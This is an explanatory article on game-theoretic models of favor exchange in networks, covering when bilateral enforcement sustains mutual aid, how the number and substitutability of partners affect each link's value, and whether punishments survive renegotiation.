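# Bilateral enforcement of favor exchange in networks: when mutual aid lasts and how many partners it can support

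## What favor exchange is and what can enforce it

Favor exchange is helping one another without payment or contract, expecting help in return later. Neighbors mind each other's children, coworkers cover each other's shifts, and friends lend each other small sums. *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2024) gives all three examples and notes that firms do something similar when they provide services whose quality no contract can specify. The subject belongs to economics and to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose.

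Suppose Ruth has to work late on Tuesday and asks her neighbor Tom to look after her daughter for the evening. Tom gives up something by agreeing, but Ruth gains a good deal more, so both come out ahead if they trade such evenings over the years. On this Tuesday, though, Tom gets nothing. Ruth has signed no promise, he may not need her help for months, and when he does she may be ill or out of town. If he refuses, he risks losing Ruth's help later and perhaps, if word gets round, other people's help. Affection and decency surely account for some of what neighbors do. The models leave these motives out so that we can see how much favor exchange the prospect of future help can sustain by itself.

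*A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (Jackson, 2019) treats a person's claim on the help of friends as a form of capital called "favor capital". The person can use it now or save it for a more pressing need. It shrinks if the friendship is neglected, and someone who keeps asking for favors without returning any will lose the friends altogether.

### The favor game

Çelebi models a single request as a game between two people, in which one asks for a favor and the other grants it or refuses. Granting the favor lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the receiver's by v, where v > c > 0. Refusing carries an outside penalty γ, of the kind a court might impose, which is normally zero between neighbors.

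| | Favor granted | Favor refused |
|---|---|---|
| Person who asks | v | 0 |
| Person who is asked | −c | −γ |

If the game is played only once, the person asked will refuse, because granting the favor means losing c and refusing means losing γ, which Çelebi takes to be smaller than c. (If γ were as large as c, the court alone could enforce favors, and nobody would have to think about the future.) Yet two people who each grant one favor and receive one end up v − c better off than two who refuse.

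Much of the older literature instead uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which both people choose at the same time and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the favor game, only one person decides in a given period, and doing the favor leaves that person worse off in that period. Any return has to come in a later period when the roles happen to be reversed.

So the game has to repeat. In a repeated game, the same people face the same kind of choice each period and care about all their payoffs, though later ones count for less. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. A payoff two periods later gets weight δ², and so on. A low δ can represent impatience or doubt that there will be a next period. In *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014) let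 the game continue after each round with a fixed probability, which enters the payoff calculations exactly as δ does. They call this probability the "shadow of the future", a term from the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

A person's continuation value is the discounted sum of everything they expect from the next period on. If Tom expects an average gain of x in every future period, his continuation value is δx + δ²x + δ³x + …, which adds up to δx/(1 − δ). This is four times x when δ is 0.8 and nineteen times x when δ is 0.95, so a modest change in patience, or in the odds that Ruth moves away, can change his continuation value several times over. The value of Tom's link to Ruth is the part of his continuation value that he would lose if he lost her as a partner. Whether he helps on Tuesday depends on how that value compares with what he would give up by helping that evening.

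An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each person, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this literature, also describes the stricter subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats by requiring the plans to remain an equilibrium after every possible turn of events, including those the plans would never produce. Çelebi uses a closely related concept, sequential equilibrium, which suits settings where people see only their own dealings.

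Game theorists call the plan "help until the other refuses, then never again" a trigger strategy. Its threat is credible because once Tom expects nothing more from Ruth, he has no reason to help her, and she has none to help him, so stopping is each one's best response to the other. Stopping for good is also the harshest punishment available to people who can punish only by withdrawing help. Raub and colleagues point out, for a similar game of trust, that if long-term incentives can sustain trust at all, they can do so under trigger strategies. Two neighbors who never help each other are also in equilibrium, however. Equilibrium analysis can therefore show which arrangements can last, but predicting which ones people will reach takes further assumptions.

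Ruth and Tom also know other people. A network is a list of who exchanges favors with whom. Two people who exchange favors are partners, and a link joins them. A person's degree, written d, is their number of partners.

### Needing help and being able to give it

A week may pass without a favor between neighbors because Ruth doesn't need a sitter, or because Tom can't come when she does. Many models combine these two cases into a single probability that a pair interacts, but Çelebi treats them separately. The need rate α is the chance that a given person needs a favor in a given period. Availability p is the chance that a given partner can help in that period.

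In each period of Çelebi's model, everyone first decides whether to drop any links. Then at most one person, chosen at random, needs a favor (the limit keeps the algebra simple), and the people able to provide it are also determined at random. If several of that person's partners can help, one of them, drawn at random, gets the request. Those two then play the favor game.

The contact rate r is the chance per period that one given partner needs a favor and the other gets the request. It depends on both α and p, and it can depend on people outside the pair. In one worked example, Çelebi sets the need rate at 0.15 and availability at 0.25. If a period is a week and Tom is Ruth's only partner, she calls on him with chance 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, about once in 27 weeks. If Ruth gains a second partner who is just as busy as Tom, the chance that at least one of them is free rises from 0.25 to 1 −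 0.75² = 0.4375. Each gets half the calls, so Ruth now calls on Tom with chance 0.15 × 0.4375 / 2 ≈ 0.033, about once in 30 weeks. The rate falls even though Tom's availability and Ruth's need have not changed, and a model that starts from a fixed contact rate would leave out this effect.

Whether the change happens depends on the kind of favor. Some favors can come from only one person, like the loan of an expensive tool that nobody else owns, or advice from the one friend who knows tax law. Çelebi calls these favors monopolistic. They can also be called fixed-rate favors, because the contact rate on a link does not depend on the rest of the network. If each of n people is the sole provider of one kind of favor, and every kind is equally likely to be needed, then the contact rate is αp/n for every pair, however many other partners either person has. Substitutable favors can come from any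 available partner. Babysitting, small loans and shift cover come close to this. Most real favors presumably lie between the two types, since a child, for example, may accept only some of the neighbors as babysitters.

Çelebi also assumes that both people can see whether the one asked is able to help. If Tom turns Ruth down, she knows whether he was unable or unwilling. This is a strong assumption. Çelebi makes it so that every refusal is observable, and says that without it the analysis would need equilibria in which people sometimes punish each other even though nobody has broken the arrangement.

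### Who punishes a refusal

Tom's reason to say yes may come from Ruth alone, from the neighborhood, or from a court.

Under bilateral enforcement, only Ruth punishes Tom for refusing her. He loses her help but keeps everyone else's. Each person's conduct toward a partner depends only on what has happened between the two of them. In Çelebi's formal definition, Ruth must treat Tom the same way after any two possible histories that match in everything that has happened between them, even if they differ in how he has treated other people. People therefore need to remember only their own dealings. In the Soviet Union, where markets often failed to supply necessities, people got goods and services through favors among acquaintances, known as *blat*. Çelebi describes these ties as mostly bilateral and thinks the same is likely of professional favors in modern societies, where people can see little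 of how their contacts treat others. The weakness of bilateral enforcement is that Tom can lose at most one partner by refusing Ruth.

Under community enforcement, people also punish those who refused a favor to someone else, so Tom can lose several partners by refusing one favor. The Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean invested in sharing information about one another's conduct and punished cheats collectively. Wolitzky gives a milder case from rural western Kenya, where some school committees pressed parents who had fallen behind on fees and recommended that the village chief visit them. A bad rating on eBay works similarly, since a seller who cheats one buyer may lose the business of many others. In each case, someone must find out about a refusal they did not suffer, believe the report, and be willing to act on it.

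A court can enforce favor exchange without a shared future or gossip. In the favor game, γ represents this legal enforcement, which lowers the immediate payoff from refusing. Genoese merchants of the same period combined a legal system with bilateral reputation, so a trader who cheated faced a possible judgment and also lost the partner. But courts are costly, and in many places they hardly exist. Even where courts work well, people rarely use them for small dealings such as an evening of babysitting. Wolitzky observes that on large online marketplaces, legal enforcement is limited to the most egregious cases.

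The Genoese example shows that courts and bilateral enforcement can operate together. It is much less obvious whether a group can add community enforcement without weakening its members' bilateral ties, and Çelebi devotes a section to this question.

### How theorists came to the question

By the 1970s, game theorists had worked out the case of a few patient people who observe everything the others do. Large groups were harder to explain, because any two members may meet rarely and see little of what happens elsewhere. Wolitzky traces the standard model of such groups to Robert Rosenthal's work of 1979. In this model, people are paired at random in every period, and each pair plays a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, used this setting to study how self-interested people might keep up a norm under which cheating one person brings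 punishment from others. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, studied the case in which people cannot recognize their opponents. Bilateral enforcement is impossible in that case, because Tom cannot withhold help from Ruth in particular if he cannot tell her from anyone else.

Sociologists approached the problem through networks. Raub and colleagues credit *Reputation and Efficiency in Social Interactions* (Raub and Weesie, 1990) with what was probably the first game-theoretic model of how networks affect behavior in a social dilemma, a situation in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. The model compares people who know only how their own dealings went with people who also learn how others' dealings went. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016),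 which later tested the model in the laboratory, calls these conditions "atomized" and "embedded".

Nava (2015), in *Repeated Games and Networks*, contrasts network models with random-matching models, most of which let anyone meet anyone. In a network model, people deal only with a stable set of partners whom they know, so they can build a separate reputation with each one. Some network models have a person deal with all partners in every period, while others allow at most one partner at a time. The second kind suits favors better, since people tend to need single favors at irregular times.

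Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012) set up their model this way in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, and most later work on favor exchange in networks starts from it. In each period, one person, chosen at random, can do a favor for one partner. If that person declines, the two lose their link permanently. The paper's authors were interested in societies where any two people interact too rarely for the threat of losing one partner to enforce favors, and where it takes the threat of losing several at once. They therefore excluded from the outset the case in which bilateral enforcement suffices.

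In a paper first drafted in 2021, Çelebi used the same favor game to return to bilateral enforcement. Earlier models of it left little room for the number of partners to matter. In Bendor and Mookherjee's 1990 model, everyone plays with everyone else in every period. In a 2019 model by Bloch, Dutta and Manea, two people who have exchanged a favor become exclusive partners and leave the network. Çelebi lets people keep many partners and separates the need for help from the ability to give it. Under bilateral enforcement, nobody outside the pair acts on news of a refusal. The network still matters, because Ruth's other partners affect how often she has to call on Tom, and his affect how often he has to call on her.

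## Two partners, then many: when granting a favor pays

Suppose for now that Ruth and Tom exchange favors only with each other. Ruth asks Tom to babysit on Tuesday, and he is free that evening. If he refuses, he avoids the cost of the favor, c, but incurs any outside penalty, γ, for a net gain of c − γ that day. He also loses Ruth's help from then on. Agreeing is worthwhile if the help he would lose is worth at least c − γ to him.

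### The condition for one pair

In any later period, there is a chance r that Tom needs a favor and calls on Ruth, which is worth rv to him on average. There is an equal chance that Ruth calls on him, which costs him rc on average. Keeping the link is therefore worth r(v − c) per period. Discounted over all future periods, this makes the value of the link to Tom δr(v − c)/(1 − δ). He grants the favor if

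c − γ ≤ δr(v − c)/(1 − δ).

Ruth makes the same comparison when Tom asks her for a favor. A link is sustainable if its future value to each side is at least the net cost of granting a favor now. The v in the inequality comes from the favors Tom expects to receive later, so how much Tuesday's favor is worth to Ruth doesn't affect his decision.

If v = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.95 and γ = 0, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 19 × 2r, so r must be at least 1/38, or about 0.026. Each partner must therefore ask the other for help at least about once every 38 periods. With the need rate of 0.15 and the availability of 0.25 used earlier, r is 0.0375 when neither has another partner. The link is then worth 1.425 to Tom, which is more than c, so he agrees to babysit. If both were free only half as often, the link would be worth 0.71 and he would refuse, even though each favor would still give the two of them a combined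 net gain of 2.

The fraction δr/(1 − δ) is the discounted number of favors that Tom expects to receive from Ruth after today, and also the number he expects to do for her. With no outside penalty, this number must be at least c/(v − c). If a favor is worth 3 times its cost, half a favor in each direction is enough. If it is worth only 1.5 times its cost, Tom must expect two in each direction.

Each entry in the table below is the longest average gap, in periods, between one partner's requests to the other at which the link can last. All entries assume c = 1 and γ = 0.

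| | v = 1.5 | v = 3 | v = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.80 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| δ = 0.95 | 9.5 | 38 | 114 |
| δ = 0.99 | 49.5 | 198 | 594 |

If we shorten the period from a week to a day, r falls and δ moves closer to 1, and the condition hardly changes. It depends on how often the two partners need each other relative to how quickly they discount the future.

An outside penalty makes the condition easier to meet. If a court could impose γ = 0.5 in the example with v = 3 and δ = 0.95, refusing would save Tom only half as much, and the longest workable gap would double from 38 periods to 76. So a court too weak to enforce a favor by itself could still sustain some links that would otherwise fail.

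The inequality assumes that Ruth and Tom ask equally often. Suppose instead that Ruth asks Tom for a favor with probability 0.06 per period and he asks her with probability 0.02. His average gain per period is 0.02 × 3 − 0.06 × 1 = 0, so he has nothing to lose by refusing her. They would ask each other for favors more often than the equal pair needs to, and the favors would create plenty of value, but Ruth would get all of it.

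### Why it is enough to check one refusal

In Çelebi's model, every pair follows a trigger strategy, in which both people drop the link after any refusal. The inequality compares this strategy with refusing once. It doesn't directly compare it with the many other plans Tom could make, such as helping three times and then refusing, or refusing only in winter.

The one-shot deviation principle removes most of this work. It holds that if a person can never gain by departing from a strategy once and then going back to it, no more elaborate departure can make them better off either. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, proves it in two steps. Suppose some elaborate plan is better for Tom than the strategy. Because he discounts the future, changes in the very distant future add almost nothing to the plan's advantage, so he can cancel every change after some date and still have a better plan,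 now with a finite number of departures. If canceling the last remaining departure would make Tom worse off from that point on, that departure is profitable by itself, because he follows the strategy afterward. If not, he can cancel it and check the one before. Since the plan as a whole gains something, this search must reach a single departure that is profitable.

*Summary of Lecture 2*, from a game theory course at the London School of Economics, gives an example of what can go wrong without discounting. One person chooses a or b in every period forever, and gets a payoff of 1 if they choose a infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. Someone who always chooses b cannot gain by switching to a once, or even a million times, but would gain by always choosing a. Discounting rules out such cases because it keeps a payoff from depending entirely on the infinitely distant future.

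That leaves little to check in the favor game. If there has already been a refusal, Ruth has dropped the link, and nothing Tom does toward her changes his payoff. If there has been none, he could drop the link before anyone asks for anything, but he would save nothing and lose the link's value. He could gain only by refusing a request, and the inequality covers that case. Tom also faces the same prospects at every request, so if helping is worthwhile on Tuesday, it will be worthwhile the next time too.

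If the inequality fails, no other bilateral arrangement can get every favor granted. Any arrangement that did would give Tom the same future gains, r(v − c) per period, and the worst Ruth can do to him is stop helping.

### Long gaps between favors

Even with a high discount factor, such as 0.95 per period, Ruth and Tom may place a low present value on the next favor, because many periods may pass before they next interact and each period lowers that value. We can account for this wait by using a discount factor that applies from one interaction to the next.

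In each period, Tom asks Ruth with chance r and Ruth asks Tom with chance r. At most one person needs a favor at a time in Çelebi's model, so the two are in contact with chance 2r. Their next contact comes one period from now with chance 2r, two periods from now with chance (1 − 2r)2r, and so on. Multiplying each chance by the weight on a payoff at that date gives

2rδ + (1 − 2r)2rδ² + (1 − 2r)²2rδ³ + … = 2rδ/(1 − δ + 2rδ).

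This effective discount factor is the average weight that Tom now puts on a payoff at the next contact. He is as likely to receive a favor at that contact as to give one, so the contact is worth (v − c)/2 to him on average. With γ = 0, the pair inequality requires an effective discount factor of at least 2c/(v + c).

With v = 3 and c = 1, the required effective discount factor is one-half. When r is 1/38 and δ is 0.95, Ruth and Tom are in contact every 19 periods on average, and their effective discount factor is exactly one-half. They weight next week's payoff at 95 percent but the payoff from their next dealing with each other at only 50 percent.

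In a prisoner's dilemma from LSE's notes, by contrast, two people play in every period. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and someone who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Cooperation can last if the discount factor per period is at least one-half. Ruth and Tom also need one-half, a coincidence of the payoffs, but they need it from one contact to the next. Because their contacts are far apart, they need a discount factor of 0.95 per period.

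The irregular timing of favors helps the two partners. If they dealt with each other exactly every 19 periods, with a coin toss deciding who needed help, the weight on the next contact would be 0.95 to the nineteenth power, or about 0.38, and the link would fail. Under random timing the average wait is the same, but the next contact may come very soon. Early contacts raise the average weight by more than late ones lower it.

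Jackson and colleagues also start from the problem of waiting. In the societies they study, r is too low for the pair inequality to hold.

### Many partners with fixed-rate favors

Now suppose Tom has d partners, including Ruth, and favors are fixed-rate, so the contact rate in a group of N people is r = αp/N for every pair. His average payoff per period is dr(v − c). If he refuses Ruth, d falls by one and he loses r(v − c) per period, exactly what he would lose if she were his only partner.

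Tom can also expect his other links to continue as before. Çelebi proves that in an equilibrium of this kind, each person believes that everyone is still granting favors, except where that person has seen a refusal. Tom therefore has no reason to fear that refusing Ruth will disrupt his other links, or to hope that the refusal will go unnoticed because he has so many friends, so he can decide about each link separately.

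The condition therefore doesn't depend on the number of partners. Çelebi's first proposition states this result in terms of stable networks, where people grant every favor and keep every link under bilateral enforcement. If c − γ is greater than δr(v − c)/(1 − δ), only the empty network is stable, and nobody helps anybody. Otherwise, the complete network, in which everyone exchanges favors with everyone else, is stable.

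In the second case, every other network is also stable, since each link passes the same test on its own. Çelebi singles out the complete network because any two people without a link would both gain from forming one. If people are free to form links, they will keep adding partners until everyone is linked to everyone else.

A very small change in the parameters can switch a group between no favor exchange and exchange among all pairs. For example, in a group of 23 people with v = 7, c = 1, γ = 0, a need rate of 0.15 and an availability of 0.25, there is no favor exchange when δ is 0.990, because a link would be worth about 0.97, slightly less than a favor costs. When δ is 0.9904, a link is worth about 1.01, and all 253 pairs can help each other.

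Çelebi calls this jump unrealistic because people usually have some partners but far fewer than they could. He cites data from 72 Indian villages with an average population above 900, where most people had at least one favor exchange relationship and more than 95 percent had fewer than five. Letting costs and needs vary from pair to pair could remove part of the jump, because some links would pass the test and others would fail it, even with fixed-rate favors. But nothing in the model would make a fifth partner less valuable than the fourth, so each person's number of partners would depend entirely on which pairs happened to match well. A villager with four partners would have to be a poor match for nearly everyone else in the village.

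The same result may explain why earlier researchers gave bilateral enforcement so little attention. In many of their models, including the one in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, each link becomes active at a fixed rate that does not depend on the rest of the network. Çelebi shows that these models are equivalent to his fixed-rate case, because any such rate can be produced by some choice of α and p. If bilateral enforcement can lead only to universal help or to none, there is little to study about networks, and community enforcement becomes the more interesting subject.

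### How a larger group dilutes each link

Proposition 1 does not limit how many partners a person can have, but the formula r = αp/N does limit the size of the group. Suppose the group grows and its members become more specialized, while people need favors as often as before. Ruth used to ask Tom whenever something in the house broke. Now one neighbor does plumbing and another does wiring, so she asks each of them less often. Her requests are spread over more people, and r falls in proportion to 1/N.

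With v = 7, c = 1, α = 0.15, p = 0.25, δ = 0.99 and γ = 0, a link is worth

99 × 6 × 0.0375/N = 22.275/N.

This is at least 1, the cost of a favor, only when N is 22 or less, so no link lasts in a group of 23. In a group of 22, everyone can exchange favors with all 21 others, although each partner asks for help only about once in 587 periods.

A member's 21 links in a group of 22 are worth about 21.3 in total, and the 22 links in a group of 23 would be worth about the same. Any member would gladly grant a favor at a cost of 1 to keep them all. But under bilateral enforcement, refusing a favor puts only one link at risk, and in the larger group each link is worth slightly less than the favor costs.

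Having fewer partners does not make a link more valuable. If Ruth lives among 100 such specialists and exchanges favors only with Tom, the chance that he provides the favor she needs is still 1 in 100. Their link is worth 0.22, the same as if each of them had 99 partners. The limit is therefore on how many specialties people's needs are divided among. Substitutable favors work differently, because someone with fewer partners calls on each of them more often.

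Patience can make up for dilution, but people in larger groups must be more patient. In this example, N(1 − δ) must be no greater than 0.225δ. A group of 100 therefore needs a discount factor of about 0.998, and a group of 1,000 needs one of about 0.9998. When the group becomes ten times larger, 1 − δ must become about ten times smaller.

All of this assumes that the need rate α stays fixed as N grows. That seems reasonable when newcomers take over existing tasks, since a new plumber does not increase the number of leaks. But a newcomer may also offer something nobody had thought to ask for, such as the use of a boat. If every new specialty adds its own needs at the same rate as the old ones, α grows in proportion to N. Then r stays constant, and a group of any size can keep all its links if a small group can. A model that fixes r and then enlarges the population assumes that α grows in this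 way, perhaps without the modeler intending it.

In the example, with 22 people and a need rate of 0.15, an average of 3.3 people would need a favor in each period, but Çelebi's model allows at most one. We can fix this by dividing each period into ten, which lowers the need rate to 0.015 and the average number of needs per period to 0.33, and raises the discount factor to about 0.999. The largest workable group is still 22.

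### Whether the link would really end

The argument so far assumes that Ruth will drop Tom for good if he refuses her. But once he has refused, carrying out this threat would hurt them both, because each would lose a link that is worth more than the effort of doing a favor. Tom might well come over the next day, apologize and suggest that they forget about it. If he expects Ruth to accept, he loses nothing by refusing, so he has no reason to babysit.

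Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise this objection to threats that hurt both sides. A subgame perfect equilibrium only ensures that neither person would want to abandon the punishment alone, but the two may still want to abandon it together. If both believed before a refusal that mutual help could last, Farrell and Maskin see no reason why one refusal should change their minds. They propose a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes future play that leaves both people strictly worse off than the play it prescribes in some other situation. The strategy "help until the other refuses, then never again" fails this test because both get nothing after a refusal and would rather go back to helping each other.

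The models of favor exchange avoid the problem by assumption. In Çelebi's model, people can drop links but not restore them, and Jackson and colleagues also make the loss of a refused link permanent. The assumption fits a quarrel that ends a friendship better than it fits a missed evening of babysitting. It is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning that led to the complete network, in which any two people form a link if both would gain from it, as Ruth and Tom would after a refusal.

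In practice, people can punish a partner without ending the relationship. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic networks* (2022), an experiment in which groups of 12 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, treats defecting in return and removing a link as separate ways to punish a defector. Ruth could likewise refuse Tom's next few requests but remain a neighbor who might help him again. The question is whether a temporary punishment can be strong enough to deter defection.

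Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation, as van Damme (1989) showed in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Early versions of Farrell and Maskin's work had held that it would not. In a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) report that it survives at exactly the same discount factors as without renegotiation. The person who cheated has to cooperate for a while as the other defects, and then both go back to cooperating. The victim gains from this punishment, so they don't want to cancel it.

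The same idea works in the favor game when there is no outside penalty. Suppose that after refusing Ruth, Tom gets no help from her until he has granted her one favor, and then they start afresh. Refusing on Tuesday would only postpone his choice, because he would still have to grant a favor and lose c to restore the relationship. If the relationship is worth at least c to him, he does better to grant the favor now than later, and if it is worth less, he will not want to grant it later either. It is worth at least c when c ≤ δr(v − c)/(1 − δ), the original pair inequality with γ = 0.

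With v = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.95 and r = 0.0375, the link is worth 1.5 to each of them at the start of an ordinary period. While Tom owes Ruth a favor, it is worth only 0.19 to him and 1.94 to her, because she can expect his help without giving any. She has no reason to excuse him from repaying, and he would rather repay her than lose the link. So the condition for one pair does not depend on the models' assumption that links end permanently.

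However, Tom and Ruth might still renegotiate a repayment of one favor. While Tom is in debt, Ruth turns down requests that would benefit him more than they would burden her. Both might prefer that she grant them and that he owe her more. Weak renegotiation-proofness does not rule out such offers, since it compares only situations within the same equilibrium. Theorists widely accept it as a minimum requirement, according to *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), but they disagree about what a stronger requirement should look like, and some stronger versions cannot always be met.

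To make up with Tom, Ruth must also believe his promise to do better. *Reneging and Renegotiation* develops a model in which people tend to distrust the later promises of someone who has cheated. In some games, this model allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach does. If Ruth expects Tom to refuse her again, she gains nothing from his apology and may as well drop him. With fixed-rate favors, he cannot then turn to anyone else for the help she used to give.

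## What one more partner is worth when partners can replace each other

When favors are substitutable and Tom falls out with Ruth, another neighbor may be free on some of the evenings she would have covered. He loses only the evenings when nobody else could have come, and how many there are depends on his other partners. The value of a link is therefore no longer fixed, and we have to work it out from the network.

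### What happens in a period, and who sees it

The order of events is the same as before, and the person in need still asks one of the free partners at random. But any partner can now provide any favor, and each is free with probability p, independently of the others.

According to Çelebi, each person in the model starts out knowing who their partners are and how many partners each partner has. After that, people see only whom they deal with, what the two of them did, and which of their own links still exist. If two of Tom's partners fall out with each other, he doesn't find out and goes on believing that they still help each other. Knowing the whole network at the start would not change his decisions, because his payoff depends only on how many partners he has and how many each of them has.

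### Alice, Bob and Carol

In a 2023 version of the paper, Çelebi introduces the idea with an example of three people. Alice exchanges favors with Bob and Carol, who are each free with probability p, independently of each other. When Alice needs a favor, Bob provides it if he is free and Carol is not, which has probability p(1 − p), or if both are free and Alice picks him at random, which has probability p²/2. With p = 0.25, these probabilities are 0.1875 and 0.03125, so Bob provides the favor with probability of about 0.219. If he were her only partner, he would provide it with probability 0.25.

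Now suppose Alice loses Bob, who was meeting 21.9 percent of her needs. She doesn't lose all of that help, because Carol can step in on days when both would have been free. Alice loses help only on days when Bob would have been free and Carol is not, which are 18.75 percent of the days when she needs something. On those days, Bob is her pivotal partner, the only one able to help. If Alice counted all the help Bob gave her, she would overestimate how much she needs him.

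Picking at random affects only how Bob and Carol divide the work. If Alice always tried Bob first, she would still find help in 43.75 percent of cases, but Bob would help in 25 percent of all cases and Carol in 18.75 percent.

### The payoff formula

We can now work out Alice's average payoff per period if everyone grants every favor. Suppose she has d partners. The chance that none of them is free is (1 − p)^d, so when she needs help, she gets it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^d. She needs help with probability α, and a favor is worth v to her. The help she receives is therefore worth

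αv(1 − (1 − p)^d).

She also has to help her partners. Say partner j has dⱼ partners, including Alice. With probability α(1 − (1 − p)^dⱼ), j needs a favor and can find someone to provide it. All of j's partners are equally likely to end up doing the favor, so Alice does it with probability α(1 − (1 − p)^dⱼ)/dⱼ, at a cost of c. Adding up this cost over all her partners and subtracting it gives her payoff:

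αv(1 − (1 − p)^d) − Σⱼ αc(1 − (1 − p)^dⱼ)/dⱼ.

Dividing by dⱼ is a shortcut that works because j's partners are all alike. Calvó-Armengol (2004), in *Job contact networks*, derives the same expression without this shortcut, in a model of how friends pass on news of vacancies. In terms of favors, if Alice and k of j's other partners are free, j picks her with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging this probability over k gives (1 − (1 − p)^dⱼ)/(p·dⱼ), and multiplying by p, the chance that Alice is free, gives the probability in the formula.

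For example, suppose that α = 0.15, p = 0.25, v = 7 and c = 1, and that Bob and Carol each exchange favors only with Alice. The help Alice receives is worth 0.15 × 7 × 0.4375 ≈ 0.459 per period. Bob and Carol have nobody else to ask, so helping each of them lowers her payoff by 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, and her payoff is about 0.384. Bob receives help worth 0.2625 and gives help that lowers his payoff by 0.033, so his payoff is about 0.230. Alice does more favors than she receives (0.075 per period against 0.066), but her payoff is still well above Bob's, mainly because she is more likely to find someone when she needs help.

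### Each partner adds less than the one before

When Alice goes from d − 1 partners to d, her chance of finding help rises by

(1 − p)^(d − 1) − (1 − p)^d = p(1 − p)^(d − 1).

This is the probability that the new partner is free and none of the others is, which is the only case in which the new partner adds to the help Alice receives. Each further partner adds 1 − p times as much as the one before. At p = 0.25, the second partner adds three-quarters as much as the first, and the third adds three-quarters as much as the second.

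The first part of Çelebi's Proposition 2 shows that if Alice adds two partners who have the same number of partners as each other, the second raises her payoff by less than the first. The difference is αvp²(1 − p)^d, where d is the number of partners she had before. It comes from the days when Alice needs help, both new partners are free and none of her old partners is. Either new partner alone would be enough on those days, so the second adds nothing.

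The table gives the chances for p = 0.25, assuming that Alice needs a favor.

| Alice's partners (d) | At least one is free | A given partner is pivotal | A given partner gets the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.578 | 0.141 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.105 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 0.763 | 0.079 | 0.153 |
| 6 | 0.822 | 0.059 | 0.137 |
| 7 | 0.867 | 0.044 | 0.124 |
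| 8 | 0.900 | 0.033 | 0.112 |
| 9 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.944 | 0.019 | 0.094 |

A partner's chance of getting the request is the average of the pivotal chances down to that row. For two partners, it is the average of 0.250 and 0.188. This is because 1 − (1 − p)^d equals p + p(1 − p) + … + p(1 − p)^(d − 1), so dividing it by d averages the d partners' contributions. The average falls as d grows, but more slowly than the newest contribution does. When Alice has ten partners, Bob gets 9.4 percent of her requests but is pivotal for only 1.9 percent of her needs, so in about four out of five cases where he helps her, somebody else could have done it.

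The gains from adding partners shrink faster when partners are free more often. If each partner is free only 2 percent of the time, two of them are rarely free together, and a tenth partner adds 83 percent as much as the first. If each is free 25 percent of the time (p = 0.25), the tenth adds only 7.5 percent as much. For a given number of partners d, each partner is most likely to be pivotal when p = 1/d. With ten partners, each is pivotal about twice as often if everyone is free 10 percent of the time as if everyone is free 25 percent of the time. Once p exceeds 1/d, partners who are free more often give Alice more help in total, but she has less to lose by falling out with any one of them.

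The calculation also assumes that partners are free independently of one another. If Bob and Carol were always free on the same evenings, Carol would add nothing to Alice's chance of finding help. If they were never free on the same evening, she would add the full 25 points. People who live near each other or share a workplace probably have overlapping schedules, in which case the gains from extra partners would shrink faster than in the table.

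However, real partners are seldom perfect substitutes. In an appendix, Çelebi allows for several types of favor, each of which only some people can provide. A partner can then be pivotal for one type and easy to replace for another. Suppose half of Alice's needs are for babysitting and half for tax advice. All ten of her partners can babysit, but only Bob knows tax law, and everyone is free a quarter of the time. Bob is then pivotal for about 13.4 percent of her needs (12.5 percent from tax advice and 0.9 percent from babysitting), while each of the other nine is pivotal for only 0.9 percent. Alice would therefore gain much more from a second tax adviser than from an eleventh babysitter, who would add very little.

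### Why a partner with many partners is worth more

Suppose that Bob and Carol, who had each exchanged favors only with Alice, begin to help each other as well. Alice gains from this. Bob used to ask her whenever he needed a favor and she was free, but now he sometimes asks Carol instead. His chance of asking Alice when he needs a favor falls from 0.25 to 0.219, and so does Carol's. In the example with v = 7, Alice's payoff rises from 0.384 to 0.394.

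By the second part of Proposition 2, Alice is better off whenever one of her partners gains a partner, and she gains twice if the new link joins two of her own partners. The last column of the table shows why, when Bob is the person who needs help. Alice does a favor for him in 25 percent of the cases where he needs one if she is his only partner, and in 9.4 percent if he has ten partners. Bob is still free just as often when she needs him.

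The effects described in the two parts of the proposition can oppose each other, so the first part compares newcomers with the same number of partners. Suppose v = 3 and Alice already has five partners. She would lose by adding a sixth who has no other partner, because the newcomer's help would be worth 0.027 per period to her but the partnership would cost her 0.0375. She would gain by adding a seventh who has ten partners. That partner would be pivotal less often, so the help would be worth only 0.020, but the cost would be only 0.014.

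Calvó-Armengol uses nearly the same formula but reaches the opposite conclusion about well-connected contacts. In his model, people with jobs sometimes hear of a vacancy they don't need and pass it on to a randomly chosen unemployed friend. Alice would prefer Bob to have fewer friends, because they are her rivals for any vacancy he hears about. In both models, Bob picks one person at random from those who qualify, so Alice is less likely to be picked as his circle grows. The conclusions differ because she wants to be picked for a vacancy but would rather he picked someone else for a favor.

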